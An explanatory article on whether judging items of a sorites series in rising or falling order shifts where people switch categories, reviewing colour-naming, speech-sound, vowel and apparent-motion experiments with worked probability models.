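# Order effects in sorites series: does judging cases in rising order move the boundary?

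## What is a sorites series, and how can the order of judging move a boundary?

A vague word has no clear line between the things it applies to and the things it does not. Standard examples are "bald", "tall", "old", "heap" and "blue". Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but competent speakers hesitate over the borderline cases in between. Their hesitation does not come from a lack of information about the hair, so counting the hairs does not help.

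Philosophers care about vague words mainly because of the sorites paradox, an ancient argument that starts from ordinary uses of such a word and ends in absurdity. Psychologists have studied the subject by asking people to sort colours, sounds or sentences that change by small steps from one kind into another. They have found that the point where a person switches from one answer to the other depends partly on the order of the items. In some experiments people hold on to their first answer, and in others they drop it early.

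### The paradox

Historians usually credit the sorites argument to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) starts with a single grain of wheat, which does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, two grains don't. If two don't, three don't. After 999,999 such steps, the conclusion is that a million grains of wheat do not make a heap. Each step applies modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B"), one of the least controversial rules of logic. The "if" premises are also hard to deny, since nobody wants to say that 4,711 grains do not make a heap but 4,712 do. The argument also runs backwards. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain makes a heap.

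The premises are appealing because of a property that the philosopher Crispin Wright named tolerance in the 1970s. A word is tolerant if, whenever it applies to one item, it also applies to any item that differs from it very slightly. Tolerance seems to be part of understanding these words, since someone who insisted that men become tall at exactly 181.3 centimetres would not be using "tall" as other people do. Dorothy Edgington, whom the encyclopedia quotes, gives an everyday example of a dieter who does not care at all about the difference that one chocolate makes to his weight, and who can reason the same way about every chocolate in the box.

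Tolerance causes a problem wherever someone can build a sorites series, a row of items that runs in small steps from a case where a word clearly does not apply to one where it clearly does, or the reverse. The items must vary along a dimension that settles whether the word applies (number of hairs for "bald", age for "old"), and neighbours must be indistinguishable or nearly so. Such a row must have a first item to which the word applies, but that item differs from the one before it in no way that seems to matter. So competent speakers, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "both must, and must not, draw a line in the series".

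Most theorists think the argument contains a mistake, but they disagree about where. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that one particular grain does turn a non-heap into a heap, but that nobody can find out which. Supervaluationists accept that there is a cut-off but deny that any particular number is definitely the cut-off. Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees between zero and one, so each "if" premise is very nearly true, but a long chain of such premises can still end in a plain falsehood. Contextualists, among them Hans Kamp and Diana Raffman, think that what a vague word covers shifts as a person moves along the row.

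### The forced march

The row of items becomes something to experiment with once a person has to walk along it. In a forced march, a term that the philosopher Terence Horgan introduced in 1994, a person must judge every item of a sorites series in turn. Some researchers call the procedure a dynamic sorites. Take fifteen colour patches, the first a clear blue and the last a clear green, with steps so small that neighbours are hard to tell apart. For each patch the question is "Is this green?", and the only answers are yes and no. Patch 1 gets a no and patch 15 gets a yes. Somewhere in between, then, there must be two neighbours to which the person gives different answers. Égré, in *Soritical Series and Fisher Series*, remarks that people in this position do draw a boundary, as logic alone would lead one to expect. (Some experimenters add a third answer for unclear items, and a run then normally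 has two switches in it.)

So in practice tolerance can be at most a strong tendency, and even a strong tendency can easily fail somewhere along a long row. Suppose that at each of the fourteen steps the person repeats the previous answer with probability 0.9. The chance of finishing the row without a switch is then 0.9 to the fourteenth power, or about 23 per cent. People approaching the green end would abandon "not green" much faster than this. Psychologists accordingly treat tolerance as a matter of probability. Egré et al. (2019), in *The Sorites Paradox in Psychology*, centre their survey on probabilistic models, which represent how small differences between items affect whether people place them in the same category.

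Philosophers first used the forced march as a thought experiment. According to Åkerman (2013), in *Forced-march Sorites arguments and linguistic competence*, they assume that a competent speaker will switch her verdict at some point. They also assume that if she goes through the row several times, starting in different places and moving in different directions, she will switch at different points, but never among the clear cases. Åkerman thinks that actual experiments appear to support these assumptions.

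He also insists that where a speaker switches is a fact about how she uses a word, and that whether it is also a fact about what the word is true of depends on one's theory. An epistemicist can accept every result from every forced march and reply that people miss the real line by varying amounts. So when an experimenter reports a "boundary", the term means only the position in the series at which a person is equally likely to give either answer, which does not by itself show anything about the meaning of "green".

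### How to measure a boundary

Experimenters usually show the fifteen patches in random order, each of them many times, and plot the share of "yes" answers for each patch against its position in the row. Raczaszek, Tuller and colleagues (1999) describe the typical result in *Categorization of Ambiguous Sentences as a Function of a Changing Prosodic Parameter*. People reliably give one answer at one end and the other answer at the other end, and items in the middle get each answer with some probability. The points form an S-shaped curve. In research on speech sounds, the boundary is most often the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent, according to Tuller in *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes*.

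Raw shares are bumpy, and with only a few showings per patch they may cross the halfway mark more than once. A researcher can deal with this by fitting a smooth curve to all the answers together and reading off its midpoint. A common choice is the logistic function:

$$P(\text{yes at position } x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-b)/s}}$$

Here *b* is the boundary and *s* sets how gradual the change is. When *x* equals *b*, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. The fitting procedure searches for the values of *b* and *s* that make the observed answers most probable.

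An invented person whose random-order boundary is 8 and whose *s* is 1 would call patch 5 green about 5 per cent of the time. That share rises to 12 per cent for patch 6, 27 per cent for patch 7, 50 per cent for patch 8, 73 per cent for patch 9, 88 per cent for patch 10 and 95 per cent for patch 11. The largest jump between neighbours is 23 percentage points, yet over six steps she goes from almost always answering "no" to almost always answering "yes". On average, then, she treats neighbouring patches much alike and still tells blue from green.

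The patches shown just before a given patch may influence how it is judged. After a good shuffle, a patch in the middle of the row follows bluer patches about as often as greener ones, so these influences roughly cancel. This makes random order a sensible baseline, but it is also a reason not to rely on random order alone. Tuller objects that shuffling destroys the traces of whatever process governs the change from one category to another, so she presents the items in order.

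The traditional explanation for the slope of the S-curve is that people's perception is noisy, which blurs the boundary. Raczaszek and colleagues propose that the slope comes instead from the effect of a person's recent history on her judgment. If people call a middle patch "green" after one set of patches and "blue" after another, then the gentle curve from random-order trials may be partly a blend of steeper curves, some shifted left and others right. Only ordered runs can distinguish between the two explanations.

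Ascending order runs from items to which the word clearly does not apply towards items to which it clearly does, so for "green" it starts at patch 1. Descending order starts at patch 15 and runs the other way. Ordered runs need a slightly different measurement, because one ascending run may contain just one switch, such as "no" up to patch 8 and "yes" from patch 9 onwards, which is not enough to fit a curve. The experimenter has to repeat the run, or pool the runs of many people, and then compute the fraction of "yes" answers for each patch. If that fraction reaches one half at patch 9, the ascending boundary is 9.

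### Three patterns and one number

The same person, whose random-order boundary is 8, now judges the patches in both directions. Tuller points out that only three patterns of switching are logically possible.

In hysteresis, she keeps the starting category for longer than she would in random order. On the way up, she denies that the patches are green until her boundary at 9, and on the way down she calls them green until 7. In enhanced contrast, which some researchers call negative hysteresis, she gives up the starting category sooner than in random order, so her boundary is 7 on the way up and 9 on the way down. If she switches at about the same place whatever the order, the pattern is a critical boundary.

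A single index, H, captures the difference:

$$H = \text{ascending boundary} - \text{descending boundary}$$

| Pattern | Ascending boundary | Descending boundary | H | Share calling patch 8 green, going up | Share calling patch 8 green, going down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 9 | 7 | +2 | 27% | 73% |
| Critical boundary | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Enhanced contrast | 7 | 9 | −2 | 73% | 27% |

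The last two columns come from the logistic curve with *s* still at 1. They show that a shift of one position can matter a lot for a borderline case. The same person, looking at the same patch in the same light, mostly says it is not green when judging in one direction and mostly says it is green in the other.

The sign of H depends on numbering the row from the clear non-case to the clear case. If the experimenter changes the question to "Is this blue?", ascending order runs from the green end to the blue end, and the numbers have to run that way too. Otherwise hysteresis gives an H of −2.

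A more serious limitation is that H leaves out random order. Suppose a participant's boundary is 10 in ascending order, 9 in descending order and 8 in random order. H is +1, which looks like mild hysteresis, and Raczaszek and colleagues would classify it that way because they define the patterns by comparing the two directions with each other. But on the way down she stopped saying "green" at 9, one position earlier than in random order, which is enhanced contrast in that direction. She probably became more reluctant to say "green" in ordered runs generally, in addition to any effect of direction. An experiment without a random-order condition cannot detect this.

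Averages can also mislead. If half the participants have an H of +2 and the other half an H of −2, the mean is zero, which suggests a critical boundary that none of them has. So it matters whether a study reports individual runs or only group means.

### Why people expected hysteresis

If a person's answer depended only on the item in front of her, direction would make no difference and the critical boundary would be the most common pattern. Raczaszek and colleagues use this as their baseline prediction. A reliably nonzero H means that something carries over from earlier items to later ones.

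Tolerance is an obvious candidate explanation. On the way down from the green end, the person has just said "yes" to patch 10. Patch 9 looks almost the same, so she says "yes" again, and that answer becomes her reason for saying "yes" to patch 8. On the way up, each "no" leads to the next in the same way. In both directions she shows hysteresis, meaning that she keeps giving her starting answer past the point where she would have changed it if she had seen the patches in shuffled order.

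Égré notes that the expectation does not depend on settling what borderline cases are. If the middle patches are neither green nor blue, a person who must choose anyway can be expected to stay with the answer she has been giving. If there is a hidden line and she does not know where it is, she can be expected to keep to her earlier classification for as long as she is unsure. He adds that both explanations may not show on what grounds she would choose to be conservative. He suggests that the middle patches contain cues for both colours, and that she goes on using the cues for the colour she is coming from until the opposing cues become more prevalent.

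The argument from tolerance also cannot by itself predict where she switches, because tolerance, taken strictly, implies that she never does, which is false. Hysteresis follows only if we also assume that the pull of the last answer fades slowly and is the main influence on her judgment. A person who has seen six blue patches in a row might just as easily be struck by how green the seventh looks beside them. Égré notes in a footnote that context often heightens the contrast between colours instead of making them look more alike.

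The expectation of hysteresis still shaped research. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley, 2013) used forced marches with coloured squares mainly to look for hysteresis, but its main finding was enhanced contrast. An earlier colour experiment by Raffman and two colleagues had found hysteresis.

Suppose people judge whether each AI system in a series is "too autonomous", where each system can do slightly more than the last without a human's approval. Judging the systems in rising order could change the point at which people first say yes. Compared with random order, hysteresis would delay that point, and enhanced contrast would bring it forward.

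## What happens when people name colours in rising and falling order?

Few experimenters have shown people a row of colours in both directions, and the earliest published result went against the expectation of hysteresis. In 1979 Kalmus reported in the *British Journal of Physiological Optics* that the name people give a colour depends on whether the wavelength of the light has just been rising or falling. His participants named patches that passed gradually from one colour to an adjoining one, and they switched names early, closer to the colour they were leaving. According to the paper's title, the direction of change also affected how people set a monochromator, an instrument that lets through only a narrow band of wavelengths.

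Kalmus's paper reached the philosophical literature on vagueness about thirty years later, after an anonymous reviewer pointed it out to Égré. In *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites*, Égré (2011) identifies two features of the procedure that may explain the early switching. Kalmus told his participants beforehand that the colour would turn into the adjoining one, and he suspected that this warning made most of them anticipate the change. He also changed the patches by hand, leaving several seconds between them. By then a person may have only a faint impression of the previous patch, so its similarity to the new one has less influence on their answer. Égré cites work on moving patterns in which slower change reduced hysteresis.

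The slow pace probably does not explain the whole result. If waiting only weakens the pull of the previous answer, H should shrink towards zero but not pass it. Something else must have made people abandon their first answer, probably the warning. Égré's description gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the shift, so Kalmus's result mainly shows that early switching can happen with colours.

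### The blue–green experiment and its reversals

The evidence for hysteresis in colour naming comes mainly from an experiment that Raffman designed and ran with Angela Brown and Del Lindsey, who study the psychology of colour vision at Ohio State University. They described it in a 2005 manuscript, *Hysteresis Effects in a Sorites Series*, and Raffman gives the full account in her book *Unruly Words* (2014).

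Participants saw patches ranging from clear blue to clear green, one at a time. They could answer "blue", "green" or "?". According to Égré, the question mark was meant for patches where neither colour name satisfied them. Raffman reads it as "borderline", and U of T Mississauga's *Out of the blue*, a report of a lecture she gave at the university, lists "borderline case" as the third answer.

A third answer allows an order effect to take more than one form. If people must choose between two names, anyone who gives up "blue" late takes up "green" equally late. With three answers, a person can stop saying "blue" at her usual place and still delay saying "green" by answering "?" for longer. Égré finds both sorts of effect in the data. On some stretches of the row, people's "blue" answers in one direction overlapped with their "green" answers in the other, and in other cases the order changed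 where people switched to "?". He reports that the switch from "blue" to "green" came at a significantly different place from the switch from "green" to "blue", both for individuals and for the group, and that the difference amounted to hysteresis.

As soon as a participant switched category, the computer reversed the order without telling her and showed her the patches she had just seen. If she called patch 8 blue and patch 9 green, for example, she saw patch 8 again next. According to U of T Mississauga, participants now called this patch green, although they had called it blue a few seconds before.

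When the order is reversed, the same person can give the same patch two different names within seconds, under the same lamp, so differences between speakers or in lighting cannot explain the change. Raffman (2017), in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, points out that only the order of the judgments varies. She thinks such shifts are what let us use a vague word for something that changes continuously. A speaker who calls patch 9 green would, at that moment, call patch 8 green too, so she does not separate the two neighbours.

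Chance can produce some of these flips, however. Take the invented participant whose random-order boundary is 8 and whose *s* is 1, and suppose that she has no memory whatever. She judges every patch afresh, with the probabilities that the logistic curve gives. Write $p_k$ for the probability that she calls patch *k* green. On the way up from blue, the chance that her first "green" falls on patch *k* is $p_k$ times the chance that she has called every earlier patch blue. The computer then returns her to patch *k* − 1, which she calls green with probability $p_{k-1}$. Adding this up over all the places where her first "green" could fall gives the chance of a flip:

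$$P(\text{flip})=\sum_{k=2}^{15} p_{k-1}\,p_k\prod_{j<k}(1-p_j)\approx 0.28$$

So a person who carries nothing over from one patch to the next would still appear to change her mind about the previous patch in more than a quarter of reversals. Flips are evidence of hysteresis only to the extent that they happen more often than this. The best comparison would be how often the same person calls the same patch green when the patches are shown in random order. The university's report says without qualification that participants flipped, which suggests a rate far above 28 per cent, but it doesn't give the rate. Neither the report nor Égré's summary gives the number of participants.

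Accounts of the experiment also differ on how much hysteresis there was. Égré's 2009 summary describes a significant displacement across participants. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013), of which he is the first author, more cautiously treats the experiment as indirect evidence, from a few participants in the reversal conditions. Raffman writes in 2017 that the results reveal both hysteresis and enhanced contrast, and adds in a note that the hysteresis is "only part of the story". It would therefore be a mistake to describe this experiment as a plain hysteresis result that contradicts Kalmus.

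### A pilot with red and orange

In 2010 Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley ran an unpublished pilot study, which Égré mentions in *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites*. Participants judged the sentence "the shade is red" true or false for each of twenty shades around the border between red and orange. The researchers expected hysteresis and were surprised to find no significant difference between the orders.

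Before judging the sentences, the participants had done a matching task with the same shades, comparing colours with each other without applying a colour word. Hysteresis did appear in that task. An unpublished pilot deserves little weight by itself, but this one raised the possibility that the order of the patches affects people differently when they decide whether a word applies than when they decide which colour a patch resembles. The experiments published in 2013 include a direct comparison of the two kinds of judgement.

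### Naming against matching

The first of the 2013 experiments had nineteen participants and two sets of fifteen shades, one at the border between green and blue and the other between yellow and orange. Each participant completed 1,440 trials. If the trials were spread evenly, each person judged every shade 24 times in each of the two tasks, which is enough to estimate an individual's boundary reasonably well even after dividing the judgments among different orders.

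The researchers had some trouble getting the lighting right. In a first pilot, they showed people the colours on a black background in a dark room. Participants complained of tired eyes, and the black made the colours stand out too strongly.

In the naming task, participants chose which of two colour names fitted the square in front of them. In the matching task, they decided which of the two end colours, both kept in view, the square matched. The enhanced contrast appeared in the naming task. On a scale from 0 for the clear case at one end of the row to 1 for the clear case at the other, the boundary lay at 0.48 when the series ran upwards and at 0.52 when it ran downwards. In the matching task, the order made no detectable difference.

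The contrast between the naming and matching tasks is the most informative part of the study, but it is hard to interpret because the tasks differ in two ways. Matching does not require a decision about a word, and it keeps a clear example of each colour in view. In the naming task, participants have to rely on their own idea of what counts as green, and the colours they have just seen may influence that idea.

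The researchers lean towards the second difference. In a note they discuss a 1981 thought experiment by the contextualist Hans Kamp, who imagined two forced marches from a clear green to a clear yellow. In the first, every shade stays in view, while in the second the person sees the shades one by one. Kamp cautiously predicted that people might go on answering "green" for longer in the second case. The researchers think he may have been right that fixed points of comparison hold the boundary in place. Without such points, though, their participants narrowed the category they started from, whereas Kamp had expected them to extend it. The researchers concede that they did not test an exact counterpart to his first case, which would be a naming task with the whole row on display.

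Égré tested himself, without taking measurements, on thirteen shades from a clear red to a clear orange. Shade 7 seemed rather red to him when he looked at shades 1 to 7 together, and rather orange when he looked at shades 13 to 7 together. This is assimilation, and it came from having only one end of the row in view. With both end colours present, as in the matching task, the pulls from the two sides might roughly cancel, which would leave the boundary at about the same place in both directions.

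The matching result also does not rule out a purely visual cause for the early switching. A long run of greens might tire the eye's response to green, making the next square look slightly bluer. If so, the two end colours in the matching task would look slightly bluer too, and the match could come out the same. A person naming the square with no comparison would have nothing to correct the error.

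In the 2010 pilot, matching produced hysteresis (a late switch), while judging the sentence produced no shift. This is a reason to be careful with the claim that matching is immune to order. In the published experiment, matching produced no shift and naming produced an early switch. In both studies, the results of the task with words lay further towards enhanced contrast than those of the task without them, and that relation may turn out to be more stable than either result alone.

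### Agreeing and disagreeing with one colour word

A choice between two names leaves it unclear what people are doing when they switch early. Someone who comes from green and says "blue" early may have become strict about "green" or generous with "blue", and her answer is the same either way. The second experiment had 26 participants and used a single colour name. People said whether they agreed or disagreed that the name fitted the square. (The study also tested descriptions such as "blue and not blue".)

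Enhanced contrast appeared again, and it was somewhat larger. The boundary lay at 0.47 in the ascending direction and 0.54 in the descending direction.

The pattern is easier to describe in the yes/no format. People apply "green" to more of the row when they start outside the green shades than when they start inside them. This is odd if the effect is a reluctance to use a colour word. Someone who starts from blue and says yes to "green" early is giving up "not green", a category most people don't picture. People switch early from whichever answer they have been giving. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which people stop using the old description once it no longer strictly fits.

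The differences are modest. Fifteen shades make fourteen steps, so a difference of 0.04 of the continuum is 0.56 of a step, and a difference of 0.07 is 0.98 of a step. These give H values of about −0.6 and −1.0. The example of enhanced contrast in the first section, with an H of −2, was at least twice as strong as any effect the researchers measured.

Even a shift of half a step changes what people say about the middle of the row. If the answers follow the logistic curve with *s* equal to 1, people in the first experiment would give the middle shade the name of the colour they were moving towards about 57 per cent of the time, in either order, and the name of the colour they started from 43 per cent of the time. With the shift from the second experiment, the figures would be 62 and 38 per cent. Near the ends of the row, the order would make almost no difference. On a steeper curve, the same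 shift would have a larger effect, but on fewer shades.

Both pairs of positions are almost symmetrical around the middle of the row, since 0.48 and 0.52 average 0.50, and 0.47 and 0.54 average 0.505. That argues against a general reluctance to use a particular word in ordered runs, which would have pushed both boundaries the same way. The samples of 19 and 26 people were small, but each person judged a great many squares, and the effect appeared in two formats. The main weakness is in the matching task, where a researcher testing 19 people could easily miss an order effect of a fifth of a step. "No order effect" there means no effect comparable in size to the one in naming.

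### Could consistency produce an early switch?

An early switch need not mean that the colour looks different or that the person has changed her standard for the word. *Perceptual Ambiguity and the Sorites* points out that people who can tell which way a series is running should stick to "not red" once they have switched to it from "red", because it would be irrational to call a shade red after denying that a redder one is.

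Take the participant without a memory once more, and give her just one memory, namely whether she has already said "green" during this run. Until then she judges each patch on its own. From then on she answers "green" every time. In random order a stray "green" at patch 6 has no consequences, because patch 7 gets a verdict of its own. In an ascending run it commits her to "green" for the remaining nine patches. The share of ascending runs in which she calls patch *x* green is now the chance that at least one patch up to *x* has drawn a "green" from her:

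$$P_{\text{up}}(x)=1-\prod_{j\le x}(1-p_j)$$

With the same curve as before, this is 40 per cent at patch 7 and 70 per cent at patch 8, so it reaches 50 per cent at about patch 7.3. In a descending run, a stray "blue" commits her in the same way, and her boundary is at about 8.7, so her H is −1.4. This enhanced contrast is stronger than that measured in either of the 2013 experiments, even though she sees every patch exactly as she would in random order.

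This matters for any study in which people know or can guess the direction of the series, and Kalmus told his participants the direction. It also matters when an experimenter scores a run by its first switch. A participant who sometimes reverses a switch, saying "green, blue, green" around the middle, doesn't fit this idea, so counting how often people do that would be a good way to test it.

The matching task suggests that consistency was not the whole cause of the early switch in 2013. People ought to feel the same obligation to be consistent when they compare squares with two end colours, yet they showed no early switch there. However, the side effect depends on stray answers, and people may have given few of them because having both end colours in view let them match precisely. With *s* close to zero, the invented participant's two boundaries would nearly coincide.

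### Early on the way out, late on the way back

Raffman's participants kept saying "green" when the patches turned back towards blue, whereas participants in the 2013 experiments gave up their starting colour early. These results look opposite but do not contradict each other, because the two procedures measure different things at different moments. When Égré first compared Raffman's finding with that of Kalmus, he looked for an explanation in the pace and the warning, which may well play a part.

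An invented participant shows both effects, and her random-order boundary is again at patch 8. She makes an ascending run from clear blue, and the computer reverses the series as soon as she says "green". On another day she makes a descending run from clear green.

| Run | Patches she calls blue | Patches she calls green |
|---|---|---|
| Out from clear blue | 1 to 6 | 7 |
| Back again, straight after the switch | 4 | 6 and 5 |
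| Separate run from clear green | 9 | 15 to 10 |

The same person shows both enhanced contrast and hysteresis on the same row of colours. On the outward run from blue, she calls patch 7 green, but on the separate run from green she switches to blue at patch 9, before she reaches patch 7. This difference between the two runs is enhanced contrast. On the way back from the outward run, she calls patches 5 and 6 green, though she called them blue on the way out. This is hysteresis, because her new answer has persisted.

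Two of the three runs go from the green side towards the blue side, but they end far apart, at patch 4 and patch 9, because her recent history differs. In the separate, complete run, she has said "green" six times, at first to plainly green shades, and has watched the shades become steadily bluer. On the way back from a reversal, she has said "green" just once, to a shade that was hardly green at all, and has only now decided to call such shades green. A complete run therefore tests how long she keeps an old answer as the colours move away from it, while a reversal tests whether she keeps a new answer when the colours move back.

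This also bears on a prediction that contextualists have been expected to make. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* quotes the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, who imagines that somebody walks us along a sorites series and back, asking about each object both times. Smith thinks we would very likely show hysteresis. As he presents it, the contextualist explains this by saying that when we classify an object, we make the same classification true of very similar objects, and so push the boundary ahead of us as we go.

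The 2013 results go against this picture before the switch, since people's answers did not push the boundary ahead of them as they approached it. Raffman's reversals fit it rather well just after the switch, when calling one patch green seems to lead people to call its neighbour on the blue side green too. Neither study quite matches Smith's walk, in which the same person goes to the far end and then returns. On his account, the return would begin with a series of clear cases, like the separate run in the table, and the 2013 results suggest that the person would then switch early.

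Together, early switching out and late switching back may also explain why descriptions of the blue–green experiment disagree. If Raffman, Brown and Lindsey's participants did both, a writer who looks at the flips will report hysteresis, and one who looks at how soon people left their first colour will report enhanced contrast. This reading fits Raffman's remark that her results show both effects, but it is still a guess about how the parts of her data are related.

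### Replications

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of these experiments by October 2026. The early switch is the better supported of the two effects. Kalmus found it with patches that he changed by hand, and 34 years later Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley found it with different colours and in two formats, while looking for something else. Only one team has reported the flip after a reversal. The only measurements of the early switch's size, from 2013, put it between about half a step and one step on a row of fifteen shades.

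## Do speech sounds, moving patterns and grasping show the same effect?

Researchers who study speech, motion and grasping have run ordered series of the same form as the rows of colours since at least the early 1990s, mostly without any interest in vagueness. The early switching found in colour naming is not the usual result in these studies. People who hear a row of sounds for the first time tend to switch late, as do people watching ambiguous motion. With practice, some listeners switch late and others early, and people picking up objects have done both.

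### "Say" and "stay"

Listeners still hear "say" when a very short silence follows the "s", but they hear "stay" when the silence lasts 60 or 80 milliseconds. In *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Speech Categorization*, Tuller et al. (1994) joined a natural "s" to a synthetic "ay" and lengthened the gap from 0 to 76 milliseconds in steps of 4, making a row of 20 sounds. In each ordered run, a listener heard the whole row and then heard it again backwards, pressing a key for "say" or "stay" after every sound. There were ten ordered runs, five starting from each end, and ten more in random order.

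The experimenters compared the gap at which a listener switched on the way out with the gap at which she switched on the way back. According to Tuller, hysteresis and enhanced contrast occurred equally often, and a critical boundary was much rarer. Nicholas Smith's imagined walk along a sorites series also goes out and back.

Chance alone could produce roughly these results. If a listener's switching point varies randomly around a fixed boundary, with a standard deviation of one and a half steps, she will show hysteresis in about 41 per cent of runs and contrast in about 41 per cent, and will switch at exactly the same sound both times in only about 19 per cent. *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling* reports that people viewing pictures that morph in 15 stages (a shark into a plane, for instance) often notice the change at different times on different trials. Tuller rejects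 the chance explanation because the mix of late and early switches changed over the course of the experiment in ways that her group had predicted.

The clearest sign of such a change comes from first runs. When Tuller's group gave people a single run through the series and back, hysteresis was more than three times as common as any other pattern, whichever end the run started from. Since there are only three patterns, hysteresis must have made up more than 60 per cent of the runs, which a boundary that only fluctuates cannot produce. Smith's prediction therefore does well, at least with sounds, for people going through the series for the first time, and much less well for people who have gone through it repeatedly.

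Tuller's group also tested whether listeners switch late only out of a habit of pressing the same key. Each listener heard the row once in order. If she first heard "stay" at the sixth sound, her next run began with the first sound five times and then continued from the sixth. She heard "say" five times before the sixth sound in both runs, so a habit of pressing "say" should have had the same effect in both. Listeners still tended to switch later in the gradual run. Giangrande, Tuller and Kelso found the same in 2003 for the perceived direction of pitch.

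However, hearing one sound many times makes listeners more likely to hear neighbouring sounds as something else, an effect speech researchers call selective adaptation. Some of the difference may therefore come from listeners switching unusually early after the repetitions, and comparing the two runs alone cannot show how much.

### Vowels, one listener at a time

Carter, Buder and Bidelman (2022), in *Nonlinear dynamics in auditory cortical activity*, made seven vowels running from "oo" to "ah" by raising one resonance of the voice from 430 to 730 hertz in equal steps. Fifteen young adults labelled each vowel 100 times each in random, rising and falling order, with a pause of about a second after each answer. They answered faster when the vowels came in rising or falling order, but their average boundary did not shift significantly.

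The researchers classified individual listeners by their answers to the third and fifth vowels, which lie on either side of the middle one. Nine listeners showed hysteresis, four showed enhanced contrast, one had a critical boundary and one was left unclassified. This is weak evidence that most people switch late. If hysteresis and contrast were equally common in the population, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur in about 27 per cent of samples of 13.

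The classification itself depends on a delicate index called Yule's Q, which runs from −1 to +1. For one listener and one vowel, write *a* and *b* for the numbers of "oo" and "ah" answers in rising order, and *c* and *d* for the same numbers in falling order:

$$Q=\frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc}$$

The rising run starts at "oo", so a positive Q means hysteresis. One sentence in the paper reverses the sign, but the definition in its methods section and its table of individual results agree with this reading. The researchers treated a Q of 0.33 or more, in either direction, as a real effect. That threshold is sensible for a vowel in the middle of the row, where a listener reaches it by saying "oo" 67 times out of 100 in rising order and 50 times out of 100 in falling order.

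The same threshold is far too easy to reach for a vowel that a listener finds clear. If she says "oo" to the third vowel 100 times out of 100 in rising order and 97 times in falling order, Q is 1, the maximum, because of three stray answers. Two of the nine hysteresis listeners had a Q of 1.00 at the third vowel, and five passed the threshold there but not at the fifth.

Carter and colleagues also describe each listener's pattern as highly stable, because her boundary in the first half of the trials correlated strongly with her boundary in the second half (r = 0.86). But this correlation compares the position of the boundary. Someone who tends to hear "ah" from the third vowel onwards will do so in both halves whether or not the order affects her, so the correlation alone does not show that late switchers remain late switchers.

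In a follow-up, Bidelman and Carter (2023, *Continuous dynamics in behavior*) tested 29 people online with the same kind of vowels, in quiet and in background noise. Again the average boundary did not shift with the order, though some listeners' boundaries shifted a lot and others' hardly at all. The researchers then pooled the rising and falling runs, so there is no second count of late and early switchers.

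Both teams asked whether order changes what people hear or only how they decide. In 2022 Carter and colleagues recorded brain activity with 64 scalp electrodes. The middle vowel was physically the same sound each time, but the brain's response to it differed between random and rising order from about 300 milliseconds after the sound began. They traced this difference to auditory regions and parts of the frontal lobes, and only the frontal activity correlated with how far a listener's boundary moved. They conclude that order acts through later stages of processing, although correlations from 15 people are imprecise. They found no difference in brain activity between late and early switchers.

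Bidelman and Carter lean towards placing the order effect at an earlier, sensory stage. Their participants answered by moving a mouse towards a letter, and the paths in ordered and random runs separated within 100 milliseconds of the sound. This is weak evidence for a sensory effect, because in an ordered run a listener can guess the next vowel and start moving before processing it. Bidelman and Carter mention that the order may give early information about the coming vowel, and leave open whether the effect lies in perception or in a bias towards certain answers.

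### Motion that people can see in two ways

In vision, researchers have worked harder to rule out habits of answering. Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, list the ways an ordinary ascending or descending run can produce a false lag. People may repeat their last answer out of habit, or wait to answer until they are certain. The stimulus may change further while they decide and press a key. They may also infer from the length of the run, rather than from what they see, that a change must be due.

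Hock, Kelso and Schöner (1993), in *Bistability and hysteresis in the organization of apparent motion patterns*, studied the motion quartet. In this display, two dots flash at opposite corners of an invisible rectangle, then two dots flash at the other corners, and the pairs keep alternating. Viewers see the dots jump either sideways or up and down, never both at once. They mostly see vertical motion when the vertical distance is half the horizontal one, and mostly horizontal motion when it is double. The researchers raised the ratio of vertical to horizontal distance from 0.5 towards 2, or lowered it from 2 towards 0.5, in steps of 0.25.

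Each trial stopped after one to six steps, and only then did viewers report whether the motion had changed at any point. They therefore had no earlier answer in that trial to repeat, and their speed in answering did not matter. Hock and Schöner show one participant's results. She had never switched away from horizontal motion when a descending trial ended at a ratio of 1.25, and she usually had not yet switched away from vertical motion when an ascending trial ended at the same ratio.

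The experiment found late switching even though its scoring favours early switching, which makes the result more convincing. A viewer with no memory, whose perception flickered at random near the boundary, would report a change at the first stray flicker. Her switches would then look early, like those of the invented colour judge who never goes back on a stray answer.

Trial length could still have misled people, because trials with more steps also lasted longer. In 1997 Hock and two colleagues ran an experiment with two spots that stay visible while their brightness changes in opposite directions. When the change is large, people see a single spot moving back and forth, and when it is small, they see no motion. The researchers made all the trials the same length by repeating the first value as often as necessary. For the participant whose results Hock and Schöner report, the middle value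 looked like motion at the end of 90 per cent of the descending trials but only 42 per cent of the ascending ones.

Uncertainty could still explain the lag, because someone who no longer sees vertical motion clearly may put off reporting a change until she is sure. In a 2005 experiment, Hock's group asked viewers in some blocks whether they had lost their first impression during the trial, and in others whether they had changed to the alternative. They put the same two questions to people judging which of two separate motion paths was longer. In the length task, the two reports came at different points, because the paths looked equal for a stretch in between. With the quartets, viewers reported losing one impression and changing to the other at the same ratio. Hock and Schöner conclude that the lag in the quartets is perceptual and not caused by indecision.

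The same finding limits what we can learn about vague words from quartets. Unlike the length task, quartets have nothing like borderline cases. A viewer who sees vertical motion at a ratio of 1.25 sees it as distinctly as at 0.5. Lag in quartets therefore gives little reason to expect lag when someone wonders whether a bluish green still counts as green.

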